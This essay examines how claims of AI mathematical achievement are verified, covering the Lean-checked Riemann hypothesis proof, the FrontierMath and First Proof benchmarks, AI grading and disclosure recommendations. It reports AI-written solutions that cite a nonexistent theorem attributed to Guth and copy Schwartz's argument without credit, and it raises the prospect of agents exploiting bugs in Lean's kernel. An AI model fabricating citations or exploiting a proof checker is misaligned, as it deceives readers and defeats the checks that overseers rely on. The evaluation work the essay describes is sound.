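A claim that a result is new can be badly wrong. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president of OpenAI, wrote in a post on X, which he later deleted, that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the solutions. An "open" listing on Bloom's site meant only that he did not know of a solution.

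The proofs were correct. Lean would have accepted them all if someone had formalized them, but the claim that AI had solved ten open problems would still have been false. GPT-5's literature search was useful all the same, because old papers often state a problem in different terms or solve it in passing, and a search for Erdős's wording will miss those papers.

Outsiders can check whether a theorem is new by searching the literature and asking specialists, though they can never be certain that they haven't missed a paper. Checking that the model found the proof itself is harder, because it may have been trained on an obscure paper and reproduce the argument without anyone, including the developer, noticing. Only a search of the training data could rule this out. The model's secrecy therefore matters much more for claims about its originality than for the truth of its theorems.

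AI systems have since done more than find references. AlphaProof Nexus and GPT-5.4 have both solved open Erdős problems, and OpenAI's collection of August 2026 includes a result on the Erdős degeneracy conjecture. It is always possible that an overlooked paper already solved a little-known problem on Bloom's list. That is much less plausible for problems that many specialists have worked on, and hardly credible for the most famous problem in number theory.

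### Seventeen million lines of Lean

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, have real part 1/2, apart from some well-understood ones. The hypothesis implies that the number of primes up to a given size stays about as close as possible to its expected value.

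Alpöge published a four-page note and a Lean archive in 14 parts, but no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the archive as 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of code, some 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) reports that the model was internal. Alpöge wrote in his note that a prose version had passed 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called that number a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages.

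The archive ends with five theorems. One is the Riemann hypothesis, and the other four state the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Mathematicians often use the name "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for a much wider class of functions, which the theorems do not cover.

Checking the statement was unusually easy because Mathlib already contained one. Experts in Lean and number theory had examined it, and nobody had chosen its wording to suit this proof:

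```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number s, and s is not 1 or a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. The definition excludes the negative even numbers because the zeros there are well understood, and it excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, although Lean assigns one.

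Volunteers then carried out nearly every check that could have been done on AlphaProof's short proofs, but on a far larger scale. The results below come from Maier, from the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and from Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein repeated the checks on servers at the University of Waterloo.

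| Check | What it could reveal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Build all the files | Missing or broken parts | No errors, in dozens of separate builds |
| Compare the Mathlib files with the official ones | Altered definitions | Identical to the last byte |
| List the axioms | Gaps and extra assumptions | Only the three standard axioms |
| Compare the theorem with Mathlib's statement | A theorem that merely looks right | Exact match in two tools |
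| Replay every file through Lean's kernel | Theorems added without a check | All 175,187 accepted |
| Run other kernels on the exported proof | Bugs in Lean's own kernel | Accepted by nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron |

The last check mattered more than usual because some of the code uses tactics that skip Lean's ordinary early checks. That left the kernel as the only safeguard, and people had found several bugs in it that summer. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that these bugs were his reason for working on a checker that comes with a proof of its own reliability. The checker, con-leche, cannot accept a proof of a false statement as long as ordinary set theory is consistent. This also addresses worries about Lean's logic itself, not just about mistakes in the programs. Somebody still has to check the proof about con-leche, but only once.

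Breitner says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. Guarding against this is sensible, but the danger seems theoretical for now.

The Lean and Mathlib communities expressed "full confidence" in the proof on 21 November, one day after its release. Their statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof, but Maier wrote that this run and the kernel stages of comparator were unfinished on the morning of 22 November. The discrepancy is small because the official kernel had already accepted every file in a separate replay, and independent kernels had accepted the export.

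Another check helps readers who would rather not trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Robin's inequality concerns σ(n), the sum of all the divisors of n. For every n above 5,040 it requires

σ(n) < e^γ · n · ln ln n,

where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. At 5,040 the inequality just fails, because the divisors add up to 19,344 and the right-hand side is about 19,237. Guy Robin proved in the 1980s that the inequality holds for all larger n if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing Lean version of this equivalence, and the combined proof passed comparator in full. A reader can now check a formal theorem that mentions only divisors, logarithms and a constant. If Mathlib's zeta function had been subtly wrong, it would have been very strange for the argument to end in the correct classical inequality.

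On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. It has about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. Rubinstein ran comparator in its strictest mode on the new proof, which took five hours, and all six kernels accepted it. His servers did not allow comparator's sandbox, but Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) got the same result with the sandbox on. Because the statements are identical, this also settles whatever the checks of the long version had left open. Sernau and his colleagues started from Alpöge's code, so the new proof is not an independent derivation.

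Outsiders thus know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, on better evidence than they have for most theorems in the journals. They know far less about the model. The account of the proof's origin, including the decisive idea that Alpöge attributes to Claude, rests on his note and a timeline from 6 October to 16 November. Nobody else can measure how much of the result was due to a specialist who had prepared for this problem since his student days, or how well another mathematician would have done with the same model.

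### The Association for Human Mathematics' objection

Some mathematicians did not regard the proof as an achievement for mathematics. The Association for Human Mathematics had already protested against OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts. Its *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) described the release as "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. The association responded to Alpöge on the day of his announcement, in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

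The second statement makes four complaints: no mathematician can confirm "with full certainty" that the proof is correct, nobody understands it, nobody can take responsibility for it, and the companies that own the models gain power over research and, through it, over much else. These complaints need separate answers, because machine checking is a very strong response to the first but does little to address the second.

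The Association was wrong about certainty, or at least set a standard that no long proof meets. Its members wrote before most of the checks had finished, but even finished checks would have left a very small probability of error. Human proofs are less certain. On the same day, according to Torres, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. The specialist Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil said that readers using AI models had reported problems in the argument. Although Masullo could explain every line, his draft was still much less certain than the 17 million lines that nobody had read.

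The complaint about understanding is largely right. Alpöge admitted that he had not mastered large parts of the argument. Rubinstein has written a guide to it with the help of several AI models, and by 22 November the guide had reached 265 pages. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen further hypotheses but does not prove any of them outright. In Lean they follow from the rest of the code, but the guide does not yet explain why they are true.

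Tao treats understanding as separate from proof and as a matter of degree. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, he listed three new AI-assisted results from most to least "digested". The first, by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, shows that an ideal, frictionless fluid can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down, in finite time. It has a proof that people can read. The second shows the same for a fluid with friction. Alpöge and Buckmaster build an approximate solution numerically and then prove that an exact one lies nearby. Specialists can follow this strategy, although the paper still needs proper writing. The Riemann hypothesis comes last. All three results have Lean proofs, so we can be about equally sure of them, but a mathematician can learn far more from the first than from the last.

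The Association argues that the Riemann hypothesis was valuable because it guided the development of whole areas of mathematics, and that the new proof fails to advance understanding in the same way. This undervalues knowing that the theorem is true. Thousands of published results begin by assuming some version of the hypothesis, as Maier notes, and those that need only the versions now proved immediately became unconditional, without anyone having to understand the proof. But the Association is right that most mathematicians also hoped for ideas they could use elsewhere, and somebody still has to extract these from the code.

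Mathematicians have begun trying to understand the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reported that hundreds of them attended the number theorist's talk about it at the mathematics department in Cambridge on 1 December. The rewritten Lean proof should make the work easier, since one of its two editions, of about 300,000 lines, is meant for reading. If the argument remains obscure after years of such efforts, the Association's complaint will be much stronger than it was on the day of the announcement.

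Who is responsible for the document depends partly on what that responsibility covers. The Association for Human Mathematics wrote that "no human being can reasonably claim to be responsible for" it. Yet Alpöge put his name to it, and Tao remarked that mathematicians at least have a human author they can ask. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof, and would have to answer for a mistake in either. But nobody can yet explain why a certain lemma is there, as an author normally would if a reader asked. Machine checking makes this kind of responsibility less necessary for establishing the theorem, because the reader no longer depends on the author's care, but teaching the proof still requires it.

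Anyone with a large enough computer can verify the proof without asking Anthropic. Rubinstein ran his checks with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, but he published the scripts, and the kernel gives the same result whoever runs them. The effort to understand the proof has relied on AI companies much more. Anthropic's staff produced the short version with Claude, and Rubinstein wrote his guide with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A mathematician could do the same work without these models, but it would probably take a very long time.

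## What does an independent test of the system itself require?

Volunteers could confirm Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis within days because the archive contained everything they needed, but the archive doesn't show how often the same model fails. To measure that, somebody has to give the model a list of problems, count how many it solves, and rule out other explanations for the count.

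### How a score can go wrong

A system's score on a set of research problems is too high if some of the problems were in its training data, so people outside the laboratory that built it should write the problems and keep them unpublished until the test. Keeping them private is hard because a mathematician who tries a question on a company's chatbot has sent it to the company. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) describe the first of a series of tests built on unpublished research questions. They tried about 20 candidates on models from Google and OpenAI before settling on ten. They switched off the setting that allows training on such chats, but Google still kept the text for three days and OpenAI for 30.

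The choice of problems can bias a test even if none of them leak. A laboratory that chooses its own problems will tend to favor those its system does well on. Outsiders who keep only the questions that current models fail will make those models look weak. Random sampling avoids both biases, and *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) applies it to conjectures from recent papers. An open conjecture has no known proof to leak, but it may be false or too hard for anyone to prove, so a failure on it is hard to interpret.

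A laboratory can also change the model during the test, run it longer on problems it nearly solved, or let a researcher point it to the right idea. The 60 solutions would then reflect the staff's work as much as the system's ability. To prevent this, the two sides should fix the model version before anyone at the laboratory sees the problems, agree on time and computing power in advance, and record everything people do. Jiang and colleagues go further and want evaluators to judge the whole workflow, including tool settings, intermediate results and the history of reviews.

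Proofs written in prose need human graders, who may judge a proof differently if they know who or what produced it, so the organizers should hide the source. The report must also cover every attempt, including blank answers and crashed runs. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether 60 reported solutions came from 60 problems or 150.

### FrontierMath

In a well-known case, OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, a benchmark used to test its own model. The research organization Epoch AI released the benchmark in November 2024. It has several hundred unpublished problems that take specialists hours or days to solve. Each answer is a number or a symbolic expression, so a program can mark it. The best models of the time solved fewer than 2 per cent of the problems. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25 per cent.

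On the same day, a new version of Epoch's paper acknowledged OpenAI's support. Until then, Epoch had not told the public that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know either. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing this until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. He also wrote that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was holding back a set of problems that OpenAI had not seen.

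Outsiders cannot verify a verbal agreement, and this one did not cover every way to benefit from seeing the problems. A developer with access to them could test several versions of a model on them and release the one that scores best, without training on them. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 10 per cent in Epoch's own test. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have got its higher score by using more computing power or better supporting software. The two tests also used different versions of the benchmark (OpenAI's had 180 problems and Epoch's had 290), and the released model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December. The gap between the scores therefore doesn't prove cheating, and nobody can say how much each of these differences contributed to it.

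OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath and its access to the benchmark are now public. In March 2026, Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that OpenAI still had access to some of the problems and solutions, and that Epoch had all of them. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) describes a second, separate part of FrontierMath made up of unsolved research problems. This part avoids the access problem because there are no existing solutions to share.

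### First Proof's open week

On 5 February 2026, the eleven mathematicians behind First Proof published ten questions from their own research. Each had a proof of about five pages that had never appeared online. One question asks whether every network contains a fairly large group of nodes whose connections among themselves are weak, in a precise sense, compared with the network as a whole. The mathematicians posted their solutions in encrypted form and released them at the end of 13 February. Until then, anyone could try the questions with any system. They had no funding for the project, set no rules for grading, and did not call it a benchmark.

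Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that their own trials with public models had produced confident proofs of all ten statements, but only those for problems 9 and 10 were correct. Keeping the answers off the internet had also been difficult. Somebody had already published a proof nearly identical to the one for problem 9, and an archived copy of Martin Hairer's website contained a sketch for problem 1, which the models failed to complete.

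OpenAI tried all ten questions with an internal model while still training it. The model solved problems 9 and 10 early in the week, problem 6 after further training, and problem 4 two days later, so no single version produced all these solutions. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, and asked it to expand parts of proofs after experts commented on them. OpenAI's chief scientist first thought that six of the ten attempts were probably correct. A week later the company accepted that its proof for problem 2 was wrong, which left problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10.

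Google DeepMind's entry was more disciplined. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that they pasted the questions unchanged into Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini, and did not intervene until it had finished. They emailed the results to the organizers 52 minutes before the official solutions came out, so Aletheia could not have copied those solutions. It returned nothing for four problems. Its designers consider this a strength because a blank answer doesn't waste an expert's time.

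They ran two versions of Aletheia and chose the better solution to each problem themselves. Experts accepted four of the six solutions from version A. Its solution to problem 7 used a rule about the shape of spaces that holds only under a finiteness condition, which the proof had not established, and its solution to problem 8 lacked detail. The experts accepted five solutions from version B, but its solution to problem 5 used an outdated meaning of a technical term. Choosing between the versions raised the number of accepted solutions to six.

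One of those six, problem 8, is doubtful. Seven experts read version B's proof, and five called it correct. None of them found an error, and they largely agreed about the mathematics, but they disagreed about whether a proof with such sketchy passages was "publishable after minor revisions", the standard Feng and colleagues had adopted.

If all these claims hold, the two companies together solved eight of the ten problems. The Harvard Mathematics Department says all participants combined solved "at least six". Nobody was responsible for resolving the difference, and some submissions were nearly impossible to check.

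### Thirty referees and four systems

The organizers took over the testing and grading for the second batch, as *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes. Mathematicians contributed questions with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages, and wrote down beforehand how hard they thought each question was. They tried the questions only on models whose providers had agreed to keep no data, and none of these models solved any of the ten questions chosen for the test. This filter probably made the test slightly harder than a random sample of such questions, but it removed only two candidates, both because a solution followed quickly from existing papers.

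Each entry had to be a program that used publicly available AI models. It received all ten questions at once, had 24 hours, and could not ask for help. The organizers ran each program on a fresh rented computer and kept the logs. They call the systems' autonomy "near-guaranteed", which seems about right, since they controlled the programs but the models still ran on the companies' servers.

Four systems took part. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given one prompt per question. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and have its answers checked and revised. ProofCouncil came from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, Moonshot from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and Momus from Princeton. ProofCouncil and Moonshot relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and Momus on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

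The organizers gave the 39 solutions animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and 30 specialists met at Harvard to referee them. The referees knew that an AI had written every solution, but not which AI had written each one. At least two referees read each solution and rated it essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit for rejection. The first two ratings counted as a pass. To prevent another dispute like the one over problem 8, the organizers defined a mathematical gap as minor if the referee was so sure an expert could repair it that nobody would need to check the repair.

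| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil has only nine ratings because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors on problem 6 until the program stopped retrying. Abouzaid and colleagues think ProofCouncil would probably have passed, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved that problem without a harness. The score is still six because a user would have received no proof. In a later press release, First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil's next score of nine was an improvement of two, which implies an earlier score of seven, without acknowledging the change. Timeouts also corrupted at least four of Momus's calls.

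Paying more did not reliably help. Moonshot cost about 40 times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and passed the same five problems. *ProofCouncil* (2026), the developers' own account, reports that their system solved six of the nine problems it completed at about $350 each, while the single prompt solved four of those nine at about $12 each. ProofCouncil also spent $951 on problem 4 without solving it.

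The referees found that the systems often proved routine steps in great detail and skipped over the hard ones. For problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem that was almost exactly what it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. Guth's paper contains no such theorem. Several solutions to problem 2 closely followed a paper by Richard Schwartz, down to his labels, without crediting him for the argument. They passed anyway, because the organizers had told referees not to mark a correct proof below "minor revisions" for bad citations. The scores therefore measure correctness, not whether a journal would accept the work.

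*Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026), the *Nature* report on the results, has a misleading headline. A question could enter the test only if a mathematician had solved it, so the human score was fixed in advance. The contributors also worked in their own fields, did not attempt one another's questions, and had far more time than the AI systems. How long a problem takes a person is evidently a poor guide to whether a model can solve it. The two mathematicians who contributed problem 6 described a serious effort over four to five months, but ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced an essentially flawless proof for $11. Guth estimated that problem 4 had taken him a third of his working time for two weeks, yet no system came close to solving it.

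### Who stayed away

OpenAI was the only large AI company to enter the second batch. Castelvecchi says the rule about public models excluded Google's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which was then unreleased. The rule allowed the public versions of Gemini and Claude, but neither Castelvecchi nor Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, says why Google and Anthropic did not enter them. Anthropic and OpenAI had both donated money to the project. The organizers disclosed both donations in their report and spent such donations on making the problems and refereeing the solutions, not on paying themselves.

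Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, told Howlett that a public service should test models the public can use. This is a good reason, but it means First Proof cannot test the systems behind most of the announcements outsiders would like to check, and could not have tested AlphaProof.

Anthropic entered the third batch in October 2026 with Siege, a set of instructions for Claude Opus 5.5. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five systems. ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of ten new problems, and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the other scores: four for MerLean (another academic harness), three for Siege, and none for Humanize (which used the open-weight model Kimi K3).

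This time a wrong proof could cost points, while a blank answer scored zero. Siege left five problems blank, but only three of its five submissions were correct, whereas GPT-6 Astra got seven out of ten right. Leaving problems blank did not seem to make Siege's answers more reliable, though the numbers are small. GPT-6 Astra scored two higher than its predecessor, but that gain is also uncertain because the problems were different. A score of five out of ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 19 and 81 per cent.

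Humanize's failure matters for later comparisons because anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model and run the same version in five years. Companies can change or withdraw the other models at any time, so it may be impossible to retest the systems that did well.

### Can an AI do the grading?

Thirty specialists spent two days on 39 solutions, or about one and a half expert-days per solution. At that rate, the 228 submissions to the Ramanujan Challenge, a competition held in July and August 2026, would take about 350 expert-days. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) therefore tested how well language models could grade the submissions.

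The challenge consisted of eight formulas with unpublished proofs and two open conjectures. The first question was to prove that

a₀ + b₁/(a₁ + b₂/(a₂ + b₃/(a₃ + …))) = 6/(3 − π),

where aₙ = −220n³ − 484n² − 301n − 42 and bₙ = 4n²(2n + 1)²(5n − 4)(5n + 6). Stopping after b₁/a₁ gives −42.37822. Including one more fraction gives −42.37505, and another gives −42.37508, which agrees with the right-hand side to five decimal places. Anyone can check this on a calculator, but no number of matching digits would prove the formula.

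Sorani and colleagues analysed 137 submissions to the eight questions. Human graders rated 54 of the prose proofs correct, 30 partial and 53 seriously flawed, and rated any accompanying code separately. Three models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, then graded the same material twice, first using only the submission and then using both the submission and the results of a pipeline. The pipeline runs the code, looks for gaps such as `sorry`, summarizes the proof and the code separately, and compares the two summaries.

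| Share of AI verdicts | Prose, no pipeline | Prose, pipeline | Code, no pipeline | Code, pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the human verdict | 66.2% | 63.3% | 54.2% | 63.3% |
| More lenient | 20.0% | 18.7% | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| Stricter | 13.9% | 18.0% | 8.3% | 10.8% |
| "Correct" when the human disagreed | 7.1% | 4.9% | 23.6% | 11.7% |

For code, the models without the pipeline matched 54.2 per cent of the human verdicts, no better than marking everything "partial". The pipeline helped with code, but for prose it only made the models stricter, raising the share of correct proofs they downgraded from 28.4 to 35.8 per cent. The choice of model mattered more. Without the pipeline, Sonnet matched the human verdict on 73.7 per cent of the prose proofs and Luna on 59.1 per cent.

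Someone relying on a particular proof needs to know how often a verdict of "correct" is right. These percentages imply that the three models gave that verdict about 145 times without the pipeline, and that the human graders disagreed with about 29 of those verdicts, or one in five. With the pipeline, the graders disagreed with about 20 of 124, or one in six. The models look more accurate when judged by their overall pass rate, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected proofs partly cancel out. Without the pipeline, the models passed 35 per cent of the proofs, while the human graders passed 39 per cent.

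The real agreement may be lower. Only one person graded each part of a submission, and the human graders had read AI-written summaries and used OpenAI's Codex to check details, so their verdicts were not independent of AI. *QEDBench* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, found that several other AI judges inflated scores. One inflated them by 0.36 on average, on a scale where human graders gave the best model an average of 0.91.

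AI graders at this level could sort submissions and point referees to likely gaps. They should not decide a published score, especially when the grader and the system under test are related models that may miss the same mistakes.

### A protocol for a system that stays in the laboratory

AlphaProof avoids most of the grading problem because it writes its proofs in Lean. Lean's public leaderboard already ranks provers by the proofs their developers submit, and Axiom Prover leads it with 264 solved problems. But the problem statements are public, and a list of solved problems leaves out how much effort each one took. Outsiders could run a stricter test without receiving a copy of AlphaProof:

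1. The organizers collect 200 unpublished problems from mathematicians who have solved them, and draw 60 at random, with fixed numbers from algebra, number theory and combinatorics. Two people write each Lean statement separately and prove that their versions are equivalent.

2. They replace five of the 60 with statements that they know to be false, which AlphaProof should disprove. An accepted proof of one would expose a bug in Lean.

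3. Before seeing any problem, DeepMind sends the organizers a cryptographic hash of AlphaProof's weights, code and settings. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the files. DeepMind also signs an agreement that the organizers will publish the result whatever it is.

4. DeepMind receives all 60 problems at once and has 24 hours. The budget is 12 TPU-hours per problem, which 30 chips can deliver in a day. Staff may restart a crashed machine but must log it.

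5. DeepMind returns a Lean file or a blank for every problem, with the search logs. The organizers run the files through comparator and count every blank as a failure.

6. The organizers publish the problems, files, logs and failures. For each failure on a true statement, they then formalize the contributor's own proof, to make sure that the Lean statement was provable.

A score of 30 on a 60-problem test would give a 95 per cent range of about 37 to 63 per cent, which is still wide but much narrower than First Proof's. For a system that writes proofs in prose, the organizers would need blind referees instead of comparator. They could also mix in some human proofs, so that the referees would not know whether a machine had written each proof.

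The protocol would test the six claims in an announcement to very different degrees:

| Claim | Laboratory runs the test | Outsiders also have access to the machines |
|---|---|---|
| The proof is valid | Yes | Yes |
| The statement matches the problem | Yes, because outsiders write both | Yes |
| The system did the work | Partly, through the deadline and the logs | Yes |
| It kept to the stated conditions | Time only | Time, computing and human help |
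| It has general ability | Yes, for problems like these | Yes, with more confidence |
| It works by the stated method | No | Partly, through experiments |

Cheating would still be possible. DeepMind could use 3,000 chips instead of 30, or make many runs and submit the best. Secret human help is less of a worry, because a team of specialists would have to solve dozens of unfamiliar problems in a day and write the solutions in Lean. Substituting another AI would be much easier, since general language models with Lean tools now solve many of the same problems. The hash would not prevent a substitution, because it identifies a set of files but doesn't show that DeepMind ran them. Logs could help, but a company willing to swap the system could also fake its own logs.

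Access to the machines would close most of these gaps without requiring DeepMind to release the weights. Observers could go to the data centre, check that the files match the hash, disconnect the machines from the internet and measure how many chips the run uses. If a full day of observation is too expensive, they could choose ten of the 60 problems at random after the run and watch AlphaProof attempt those again. AlphaProof samples its tactics at random, so the results would not match exactly, but if it had solved eight of the ten unobserved and only one under observation, DeepMind would need to explain the difference.

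Observers could also ask DeepMind to switch off parts of the system. Running AlphaProof with and without its tree search, on the same problems and with the same compute, would show whether the search still helps after training. The same comparison for test-time reinforcement learning would need more compute, perhaps 50 TPU-days for each of ten problems. To measure how much the 80 million translated training problems contributed, somebody would have to train the network again without them.

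## What should a laboratory publish with an announcement, and why is some of it withheld?

A test like the one above would take months to organize and would need DeepMind's agreement. Readers of an ordinary announcement have only what the laboratory chooses to publish. The laboratory could publish much of the same evidence with little extra work, since after running a model on a list of problems it already has the prompts, running times and failures on its computers. In September 2026, a group of mathematicians listed which of these records they wanted to see.

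### A hundred results without details

In a post of 21 September 2026, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, OpenAI wrote that a model it had begun training on 28 August had solved "more than 100 long-standing open problems", but gave no details of the solutions. Readers cannot check any of the claims in such an announcement, not even that the proofs are valid.

Mathematicians were already angry: ten days earlier, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) had presented a declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners against the AI companies' push to solve famous problems. OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. According to the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), those mathematicians decided to form AGMAI as an independent group instead and invited others to join. Its nine unpaid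 members include Gowers, who had marked AlphaProof's solutions, and Nikhil Srivastava, an organizer of First Proof.

Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the group's members signed nothing limiting what they may say in public, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements. He also concedes that the laboratories can ignore the group's advice or use it for publicity. One reader, Jerome Buzzi, doubted that the companies lacked advice, since they could easily have hired academics to teach them academic standards. Hairer had already argued in the post that mathematicians who refuse to explain how to do better can hardly complain afterwards about "abject levels of scholarship".

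The group asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. It published its recommendations on 29 September and reported that "a clear plurality of respondents" supported them. A plurality can be less than half, and people with strong views are more likely to answer such a survey. The replies also concerned one situation at one company, but the recommendations address every laboratory whose models may greatly affect mathematics.

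*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* first asks laboratories to "stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models" that other scientists cannot use. It then gives recommendations for laboratories that continue to do so.

### What the Advisory Group wants to see

If a mathematician at the laboratory fully understands a result, the group wants the usual procedure of a preprint, peer review and talks. The longer list below is for results that nobody understands yet. The second column links each item to the claims in an announcement, and the third gives an estimate of how much a competitor could learn about the system from that item.

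| What the laboratory should publish | Claim it helps to test | Does it reveal the method? |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of earlier work that contains related ideas | The result is new | No |
| A proof written like an ordinary paper | The proof is valid | No |
| A copy in a repository that no AI laboratory controls | The proof is valid, in a fixed version with its corrections | No |
| The model's name | The system has general ability | No |
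| The prompts | The system did the work | Sometimes |
| A summary of the reasoning | The system did the work | A little |
| The time taken and the estimated cost | It kept to the stated conditions | A little |
| A formal proof with a challenge file for comparator | The proof is valid, and the statement matches | No |
| How the laboratory chose the problem | The system has general ability | No |
| How many comparable problems the model failed to solve | The system has general ability | No |

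Prompts matter because a person can put the main idea into the question, such as the hint about ab + 1 for Problem 2, and the finished proof would look the same either way. A prompt reveals something about the method only if it includes a company's instructions for coordinating its agents. A rival can estimate a model's size from time and cost together, but only roughly.

The group put citations first, and the dispute over OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 shows why. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller and a collaborator, and that OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own. Miller called this research misconduct. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist, found that the key step in the construction of a non-sofic group combined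 ideas from 2016 and 2019 papers. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best with the attributions and blamed the company's publicity, which had described a decade without progress. OpenAI corrected the wording. A spokesperson replied that the company was "meeting the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians" and would make small updates to the paper.

Nothing in the table helps to test whether the system works by the stated method. The group does not ask for the network design, training data, code or weights, so a laboratory could follow nearly all of its advice and keep its method secret. This makes the list hard for a laboratory to refuse, but without the training data, outsiders cannot rule out that a proof was already in it.

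### A stricter checklist and an older declaration

Jiang and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to 20 October 2026, propose a reporting checklist with seven fields: the target and the fidelity of its formal version, the scope of verification, the workflow and resources, the outcomes of all attempts, the artifacts, the human contribution, and originality and review. They want laboratories to fill in every field or mark it as not applicable, so that readers can tell an irrelevant question from one the laboratory preferred not to answer.

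Their checklist includes several items that the Advisory Group leaves out. One is important human interventions, such as choosing between drafts or correcting a formal statement. Another is stopping rules, from which readers in July 2024 could have learned whether DeepMind had decided beforehand how long AlphaProof could run. The checklist also includes the attempts that a checker rejected, which would show how many of a model's proposed proofs were wrong.

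The longer checklist includes more of what companies guard, such as model and tool settings and, where lawful and practical, the raw record of each run. The group's shorter list is therefore the more realistic request for a company that would refuse the whole checklist.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) had addressed the matter from the mathematicians' side in June. It grew out of a conference in Leiden in September 2025, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. The declaration has fewer technical requirements. It says that mathematicians should add a section on tools and computing resources to their papers, and that their organizations should insist on peer-reviewed publication and not accept a press release or blog post as a substitute. It objects in particular to announcements that treat success on selected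 mathematical tasks as a measure of a commercial product's general reasoning. In the terms used here, such announcements go from a valid proof to a claim of general ability without evidence that one supports the other.

The two documents differ on results that no person understands. The *Leiden Declaration* makes only human authors responsible for correctness and reserves credit for people. The Advisory Group accepts that laboratories will publish proofs nobody has understood, and asks them to pay for people to study those proofs, with existing nonprofit institutions deciding who gets the money.

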